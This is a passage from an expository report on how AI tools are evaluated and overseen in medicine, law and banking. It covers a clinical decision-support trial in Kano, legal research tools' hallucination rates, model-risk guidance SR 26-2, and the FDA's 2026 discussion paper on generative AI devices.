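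I don't expect any one measure to be enough. It would be more practical to use note quality to catch problems early, a broad patient outcome with a margin set in advance to check for harm, and separate trials for a few serious conditions. Most of the tool's advice would still be untested against patient outcomes.

### A result for one version of the model

Agweyu and colleagues call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability" because performance depends on the model version and the patients. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with another model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

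The two Penda studies used different releases of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that the first study used the August 2024 release, while the trial article names the May 2025 release. The trial enrolled its first patients in April, so the earliest visits probably used a third release.

The trial was fast by medical standards. It enrolled patients over 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, whereas MASAI took almost five years. But analysis, review and revision took longer than the trial itself, and the journal did not accept the article until June 2026. By July 2025, OpenAI had already reported that its newer o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of health questions.

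A better model might raise fewer false alarms and catch more mistakes, but it would not necessarily help more patients, because officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. OpenAI wrote that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". A new model could also make things worse even if its medical advice were just as good. Penda sets the threshold for a red alert with written instructions and examples, and a different model might issue more alerts under the same instructions, which officers might start to dismiss. Longer use could also teach officers or, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, erode their skills.

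Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical, but Penda could test some of these changes quickly. The researchers plan to release the anonymised notes, GPT-4o's replies and the patients' outcomes for the 2,000 visits they reviewed in depth. Running a new model on the same notes would show which alerts appear, disappear or change colour, and doctors could examine those cases before any officer sees the new version. Penda could then run the model in its clinics with its alerts hidden, to check its speed and how many alerts it produces. After that, it could show the alerts to a few randomly chosen officers to see whether they follow the advice.

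## Decision support in Nigeria: when expert reviewers and treating doctors disagreed

In the Kenyan trial, doctors who read the notes saw better care with the AI, but patients did not clearly do better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Jason Abaluck of Yale University and four colleagues, January 2026) describes a study that checked this kind of expert grading by having a second clinician examine every patient at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Academic doctors who read the records preferred the care plans that health workers had revised with a language model's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

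### Two plans for every patient

The study's 21 health workers were community health extension workers. They have a three-year diploma that covers prevention, basic treatment, maternal health and referral, and in rural Nigeria they may be the main clinician a patient sees. Each visit had five steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a likely diagnosis, tests and treatment. She could make a drug conditional on a test result.
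2. The record system sent her note to a language model, with instructions to reply briefly, as a senior physician would, and to suggest only tests the clinic could do. She then revised the plan if she agreed with the advice.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, made a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. They ran these extra tests after the patient had gone home, so the results could not influence the physician's own choice of tests.
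5. The physician, usually that evening or the next day, reviewed all the results and rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

No patient received treatment on the model's advice. For ethical reasons, the health workers ordered no tests and told patients nothing about their diagnosis, so the model could not affect the physician's care. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also meant that the study could compare only plans and cannot show whether anyone would have recovered faster.

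The study covered 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May 2025. For almost four weeks, a fault in the record system meant that physicians always read the unassisted plan first. The researchers discarded the ratings from that period but kept the plans and test results. That left 491 visits with correct blinding, 450 of which had physicians' ratings. The fault would have favoured the AI, because physicians rated whichever plan they read first more harshly. Blinding was still imperfect after the repair, since physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

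### What the physicians and the laboratory found

After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed a prescription in 54% of visits, a diagnosis in 41% and a test order in 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half of them said at the end of the study that its advice had contained errors. They had to document each error they reported, which may have discouraged them from reporting more.

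The physicians found an error in about 64% of the unassisted plans, which left plenty of room for improvement. With the model's help, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 2.2). The physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm in 51% of cases, and in the rest they favoured the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one. With the model's help, health workers forgot a needed drug slightly less often (down 2.5 percentage points from 38%), but they ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless (up from 8 to 10 per 100 patients).

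The result is fairly precise for 450 patients because each patient had both plans, so differences between patients cancel out. The standard error on the share of plans with an error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers used only the first plan each physician read. A study that compared different patients would have needed about eight times as many for the same precision.

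The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under the health worker's plan instead of the physician's. The researchers gave them a scale of typical mistakes, on which an unnecessary antibiotic for a child counts as 5 hours lost and failing to treat a child's malaria as 11 weeks. With the model's help, the share of plans with the most serious losses fell by about one percentage point. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from a few visits where a large error is possible, but the evidence for this is weak.

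The laboratory tests gave a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. This table covers patients with a known result and counts those without symptoms as healthy.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Unassisted plans: tests ordered | 313 | 27 | 41 |
| Unassisted plans: cases those tests would find | 13 | 2 | 4 |
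| Assisted plans: tests ordered | 290 | 41 | 65 |
| Assisted plans: cases those tests would find | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physicians: tests ordered | 138 | 14 | 20 |
| Physicians: cases those tests would find | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The model's advice led health workers to order fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection. The model's instructions may partly explain this, because they discouraged malaria tests when something else explained the fever and recommended an anaemia test for chronic tiredness. The extra urine tests might still be worthwhile, since they cost about 50 cents each and found one more infection. Treatment for the three conditions was no more accurate with the model's help.

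In one case, a health worker's plan got worse even though the model's advice was sound. The advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. She removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right, but under the revised plan the patient would have received it without a confirmed diagnosis.

The table also shows that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, so a plan that differed from a physician's was not always worse. The physicians ordered far fewer tests than the health workers, but they missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia and found fewer malaria cases.

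### Why the academic reviewers preferred the assisted plans

Three doctors from Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the records of 59 patients. Two of the three rated each patient's plans without knowing which was assisted. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The reviewers' preferences are therefore weak evidence about the other 600 patients, but the two groups of doctors can be compared on these 59.

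| Change with AI, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that risk short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

Chance could explain all the on-site physicians' figures. The gap of more than 30 points in the last row is probably real, but the two groups hardly differed on long-term harm. On short-term harm, they agreed about individual plans barely more often than they would have by chance.

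One explanation is that the academic reviewers could judge only the written notes. Suppose a woman comes in with a fever, and the health worker does not ask whether it hurts to urinate. Her note lists the fever, a malaria test and a drug to give if the test is positive. The model, which has only this note to work from, suggests the right dose, plenty of fluids and a return visit if the fever lasts. The revised note is more complete and consistent, so a reviewer would reasonably give it a higher mark. The treating physician asks the missing question, learns that the woman has a urinary infection, and sees that both plans miss it.

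This explanation only partly fits the Kano results. The academic reviewers also had the on-site physician's note and all the test results, so they would have known about the infection in this example. They lacked only what the physician had learnt but not recorded, such as how ill the patient looked or whether she was likely to take a daily pill.

The researchers' reading of the cases suggests that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure account for much of the disagreement. The instructions told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in the sample reply the researchers printed, about a patient with a painful leg joint, the first recommendation is to recheck a blood pressure of 163/107 that was already recorded in the note.

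The academic reviewers had more training than the on-site physicians and may have been right about blood pressure, which does its damage over years. Or the physicians, having met the patients, may have judged that the extra treatment would not work or was not what the patient wanted. The study can't separate these explanations because the two groups differed in both training and information. It could have if the on-site physicians had also rated plans for their colleagues' patients from the records alone. Any difference between their two sets of ratings would then come from meeting the patient.

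### Health workers barely filtered the advice

Makers of advisory AI often rely on the professional to reject bad advice. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, sort each recommended change by whether it would move the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI recommended 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plans closer together, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the rest had no clear effect.

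Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% were helpful by this measure, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. They rejected 63% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the physician and 66% of those that would have taken them further away. Dividing the average number followed by the average number made, for each type of advice, gives more uneven results.

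| Type of advice | Followed, if closer to the physician's plan | Followed, if further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Other care instructions | 34% | 11% |
| Patient's history and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Health workers had some skill at judging advice about drugs and care instructions, but almost none at judging advice about tests. More than half of the test suggestions led away from the physician's plan, and health workers accepted them readily. They rarely acted on suggestions about history and examination, most of which were helpful. These two tendencies largely cancelled out their better judgement about drugs and care instructions.

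These percentages depend on GPT-5's sorting and on treating the physician's plan as correct. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides by the same team, gives an earlier, preliminary count of only 2.8 suggested changes per patient. In that count, relevant suggestions addressed fewer than 10% of the differences between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. If that is right, even a perfect filter on the suggestions would have left most of those differences.

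The researchers then tested whether missing information had misled the model. They replaced the patient history and examination notes in each health worker's plan with the physician's and ran the model again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved. Suggestions that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions did not clearly change. Across all types of advice, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that disagreed with the physician's plan. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also left out a great deal.

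### Trials on written cases

Most earlier evidence on language models and doctors came from vignettes (written descriptions of patients). In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to solve up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders scored both their reasoning and their final diagnoses, and the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

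These physicians apparently did not benefit from good advice, whereas the Kano health workers also accepted a lot of bad advice. Goh and colleagues suggest better training in how to question the model. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test any explanation of why physicians with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone.

In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and further tests in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2), and this time they matched the model working alone. Their answers were also longer, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for good suggestions, up to a limit on each question, but did not deduct points for wrong ones, so the scoring could not have detected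 useless extra tests, the main fault the Kano physicians found. In a separate analysis, 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it were rated as potentially causing severe harm.

Both trials used a model that is now several generations old. In a later trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands worked through vignettes, and those with GPT-4o did significantly better. Newer models may well raise vignette scores further. But a vignette already includes the relevant history and examination findings and leaves out most of what doesn't matter. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their cases did not test interviewing or data collection.

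The same limit applies when experts grade written answers to health workers' questions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians, using 5,609 questions from Rwandan community health workers. Such a comparison can show which model answers medical questions better, and it costs far less than examining every patient twice, but it cannot show whether a health worker's question left out an important symptom. Experts who grade a mammogram reading can check it against a biopsy, but most primary care visits have no equivalent check, which is why the Kano team needed both a second examination and laboratory tests.

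When Abaluck and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two studies of language-model support in live clinics, and both had judged quality afterwards from the records. The Kenyan trial, which used a different model and had better-trained staff, has since found a similar gap between ratings and results, so the problem is probably not specific to Kano. But the Kano and Kenyan studies are too few to show how often notes are rated highly with no clear benefit to patients.

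### Limits of the Kano study

The paper had not been peer reviewed when it came out, but World Bank staff reproduced its results from the data, which are not public. The trial's registration, Abaluck (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, lists the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini as the source of all the advice. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, call the model GPT-4. The registration is more likely to be right because it is more specific. The study tested one model with one set of instructions, and it may understate what a current model could do.

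The health workers were also treating patients outside their usual scope. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, and a referral might have prevented many of the errors. According to the slides by Sautmann and colleagues, these health workers were better trained than most, they knew nobody would carry out their plans, and the study took place outside the malaria season. A health worker whose plan will be used might read the advice more carefully, or might have less time to read it.

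The confidence intervals treat patients as independent, although only six physicians gave the blinded ratings. Physicians with different views on blood pressure might have favoured the assisted plans.

The World Bank's edition of the paper concludes that language-model support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That is fair for a tool that comments once on a finished note, but too broad for language models in general. Some newer systems, such as the one described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, interview patients directly and could collect facts that a health worker would have missed. The Kano model relied on health workers to ask its questions, and they followed only 22% of its suggestions about history and examination.

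## Legal research assistants: release without outside approval

American lawyers can buy AI research tools that no public authority has reviewed. Medical decision support software is exempt from the FDA's device rules only if it meets certain conditions, but no agency is responsible for approving legal software. Instead, the lawyer who signs a court filing is accountable for everything in it, whatever tools she used.

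This arrangement relies on checking the software's answers. A lawyer can open a case the software cites and see whether it supports the point, whereas the Kano researchers needed a second examination and laboratory tests to judge a plan. When researchers checked the leading tools in 2024, they found wrong or wrongly sourced answers far more often than the makers' advertising suggested.

### What the makers promised

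A language model that answers without looking up sources can invent a court case that looks real. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing several that ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy. The software searches a legal database for documents related to the question, then passes them to the model, which writes an answer that links to them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

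Both steps can go wrong. The search may find a document with similar wording from another state, or a decision that a higher court has since overruled. A judgment also sets out the losing side's arguments, and the model may mistake them for the court's decision.

### The Stanford test

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered 202 questions in advance so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight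 that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. These are their examples for the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
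| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucination |
| No | Hallucination |

LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited the same famous case in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. Their wider definition is closer to what lawyers need. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and says evaluators should judge whether each important claim has support from an authority that applies in that court, on that date and at that stage of the case.

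| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucination | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |

The fourth row follows from the first three. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it seldom gave a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it gave were wrong or wrongly sourced.

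Westlaw's answers were longer, which gave them more room for mistakes. If its tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its answers would have contained one, so length may explain roughly half of the gap. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a case, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI, whose most common fault was failing to find the right documents. In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what a court had decided. In another, it reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

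Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but kept the text that relied on them. If so, lawyers had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, grading a sample of 48 answers from the written instructions alone, agreed with the original label on 85% of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.77, far higher than among the physicians who rated notes in Kenya. With 202 questions, the true hallucination rate on questions of this kind could be from about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and from 26% to 40% for Westlaw.

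### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The team tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's how-to guides rather than case law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) complained that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim about the Westlaw tool without saying that they had tested a different one.

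Those criticisms were fair. After the study came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool they had left out, and in late May they ran the same questions on it. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the LexisNexis product. The team also rechecked every answer it had labelled a hallucination, which barely changed the results. The peer-reviewed version (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same error rates.

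LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data suggested a much lower rate. Thomson Reuters said its tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. Before release, the company tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. This resembles the first stage of medical testing, but nobody outside the company could inspect the questions or grades.

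The researchers accept that they chose hard questions and that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. But the unusual questions do not explain the result, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, the oddest in the set, and hallucination rates stayed high on general legal research. Everyday questions may well be easier, but without the company's data, outsiders cannot tell whether they are easy enough to explain the gap between 33% and 10%.

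### Newer products and the latest independent test

All these results are for software from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool before the study came out, and both companies have since launched new products. People still cite the old figures as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, a 2026 review, states in the present tense that such systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites the same study for an error rate of about one in six.

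The most recent independent comparison of commercial products appears to be Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 legal research questions. Accuracy counted for half of each score, and the rest depended partly on how well sources supported the answer. According to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI scored 69%.

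The lawyers' score shows that people make mistakes in legal research too. But some of the questions suited software, such as how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Answering that means searching the law of all 50 states.

The report included no product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then declined to have its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than those of the market as a whole. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that many legal benchmarks reward fluent answers to isolated tasks and so make products look more alike than they are.

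In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One case cannot show how often this happens, but here a product with access to a full legal database did not prevent the kind of error that the Stanford team had warned about.

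### Randomised trials with law students

Accuracy tests leave out the lawyer, just as tests of mammography software on stored cases leave out the radiologist. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial to include people doing legal work, gave law students GPT-4 without a legal database. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

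Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI is a RAG product from the legal publisher vLex, while OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. The 127 students each completed six assignments, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). As in a reader study, having each student work under every condition largely removed the effect of differences in ability.

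LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reported that both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments and saved time in nearly all of them. The trial supports the view that newer tools help with quality as well as speed, at least for students on tasks of this length. It did not test experienced lawyers, who may gain less.

The evidence on hallucinations is weaker. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reported that work done with Vincent contained far fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and fewer than even the students' unaided work. The first claim is plausible, because Vincent draws on a database of real cases, which should reduce hallucinations. The second needs more caution, because vLex sells Vincent and the trial produced at most 254 pieces of work in each condition. If 2% of them contained a hallucination, that would be about five per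 condition, and a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

Schwarcz and three colleagues published another trial in April 2026, with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that students who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles at least as well afterwards. That is reassuring about a single exercise, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill over years of use, the concern raised by the Polish colonoscopy study.

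### Courts as a form of surveillance

Errors in legal answers come to light when an opposing lawyer or a judge looks up a citation, and nobody has to report them to a regulator. The rules of professional conduct, which in most US states are versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, then determine who is responsible. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise assistants who are not lawyers. In *Farris*, the judges held that a lawyer fell short of his duty by leaving his staff to check the AI's work, and they called new technology "no substitute for tried-and-true safeguards managed by practicing attorneys".

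By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

The nearest thing to a national incident database is *AI Hallucination Cases*, run by one man, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave a total of 129 cases around May 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a count of 1,545 in early June 2026. By 10 October there were 2,184, of which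 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Between June and October, the list grew by about five cases a day.

Like the FDA's count of device reports, the total cannot give an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, or what share of the invented material went unnoticed. The list could grow even if the tools are getting more reliable, because more people use AI or judges have become quicker to suspect it.

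The database also over-represents errors that are easy to spot. A quick search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find that it was cited for the wrong point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked a commercial tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable but misdescribed the case it cited. Mistakes in contracts and private advice are even less likely to reach the database, because a judge may never see them.

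These records are better than the FDA's device reports in one respect, because a court has usually examined the error and published its reasons, and the opposing side had a motive to look for it. Charlotin's list is good evidence of how the errors happen and how courts respond, but it provides little evidence about which product is safest.

### How banks check their models

Banks also don't need a permit for each model they use, but US supervisors expect them to do more than rely on the person who uses the result. For 15 years the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It called for experts who had not built a model to test it before the bank relied on it, and for the bank to keep monitoring it afterwards. Banks ran these checks themselves, and supervisors could examine how well they worked.

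On 17 April 2026 the agencies, now joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps three main kinds of check:

- Reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the data behind it.
- They compare its outputs with what actually happened.
- After the model enters use, staff watch for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change.

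Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 loans, or 2%, will default, and 260 do. If borrowers default independently, the excess is more than four standard deviations. The bank would learn that its forecast was wrong, but the reviewers would still have to work out whether the model or the economy was responsible, because a recession can make many borrowers default together.

In most cases, the agencies expect banks to validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been validated, it should limit or closely monitor the model's use until validation is done. The reviewers need enough expertise and independence to challenge the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These principles also apply to products from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

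The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

It also excludes generative AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and AI agents. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general duties. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves banks to work out the details themselves. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on the subject but had not yet done so in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Large banks therefore have no specific guidance on validating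 a language model that drafts legal memos, though they do have it for models that estimate loan losses.

### Should the lawyer's duty be enough?

Leaving the duty with lawyers lets useful tools reach them quickly. GPT-4 did little to improve the quality of students' work, but the tools of late 2024 improved it a good deal, and an approval process as slow as the MASAI trial would have delayed that improvement by years. Lawyers also have a strong reason to be careful, because courts can punish them personally. And a tool can save time without being perfect. Dahn (2024) argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, written for Thomson Reuters, that the debate has neglected how much harm errors do and how useful an answer with an error in it can still be.

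That argument is reasonable if lawyers check the answers, but checking uses up much of the time saved. Suppose a question takes an hour to research by hand. The tool answers it in a minute with eight citations, and each takes five minutes to read. A lawyer who reads them all saves 19 minutes, while one who reads none saves 59. Automation bias makes it more tempting to skip the reading, especially after a run of correct answers. If one answer in six contains an error and a lawyer catches four errors out of five, one answer in 30 still misleads her.

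A lawyer who checks every citation can still miss some errors. If the software fails to find the decisive case, she has no link to open and must repeat the search herself to notice the gap, much as a doctor has to search the bowel for polyps that detection software did not mark.

Clients are in an even weaker position. They usually hire a lawyer because they cannot judge legal work themselves, and they may never learn that a wrong answer led to a worse settlement. Sanctions come after the harm and fall on the lawyer, although only the vendor can fix the software.

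Relying on each lawyer to test the product also wastes effort. At half an hour per answer, grading 202 answers takes about 100 hours. If 1,000 law firms each ran that test on the same product, they would spend about 100,000 hours learning what they could all have learned from one published test. Most small firms will not run it. Bar associations tell lawyers to understand the risks of their tools, but when Magesh and colleagues wrote, no legal AI company had published the information they would need to do so.

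However, requiring a permit for every version would be hard to justify. Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the few weeks of the Stanford test, so an approval could be out of date before a regulator announced it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast.

An ongoing public test would meet most of the objections on both sides. An independent body could run it on each major release, using questions the vendors had not seen, and publish every result. Lawyers would still have a duty to check the output, but they would know which errors to look for. In 2024, Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium to develop shared benchmarks. The test would be more useful than the 2025 comparison only if vendors could not withdraw after seeing their scores.

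## The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI: testing software as doctors are tested

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The agency is considering whether to assess such software roughly as the medical profession assesses doctors, with exams, supervised practice and periodic checks afterwards.

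The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency says the paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. In the paper, the FDA put 26 questions to the public, with answers due by 19 October. Many companies had expected draft guidance at this point, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

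### Too many cases to sample

Makers usually test AI devices on a representative sample of the inputs the devices will receive. The FDA doubts that this can work for generative AI because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (FDA paper, quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Cognita and Aidoc are each developing a generative AI tool that drafts a preliminary report from a chest X-ray for a radiologist to correct and sign. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA gave both tools a "Breakthrough" designation in 2026, which brings help with development and review but no permission to sell.

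Annalise.ai's older program can report 124 kinds of finding on a chest X-ray. Those make 7,626 possible pairs, so a test with 20 X-rays of each pair would need more than 150,000 images. Some pairs are so rare that nobody could collect 20. A drafting tool can also make mistakes that are not on any list of findings. It might place a real problem in the wrong lung, or report "no change" from an earlier X-ray that the patient never had.

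The FDA compares testing generative AI to testing clinicians, who "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*). Examiners test doctors' knowledge and reasoning on a limited number of cases and infer how they would handle others. The agency calls its version for AI a competency-based approach and cites academic proposals for licensing medical AI, including one in *JAMA* by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

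### Two axes of risk

The amount of evidence a product needs would depend on its risk, which the FDA would judge by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a risk score. The next level directs the user towards an action, the third takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent acts alone.

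These examples come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics helps device makers obtain clearance and has lobbied for some of the ideas in the FDA's paper.

| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

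The FDA also lists factors that could change a product's position. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because the less expert user is less able to spot a mistake. A chatbot may begin with general information and gradually start telling the patient what to do. According to Innolitics, an instruction would still count as an instruction if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor", though Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes that point as still under consideration. Sending every patient to hospital as a precaution would also count as an error.

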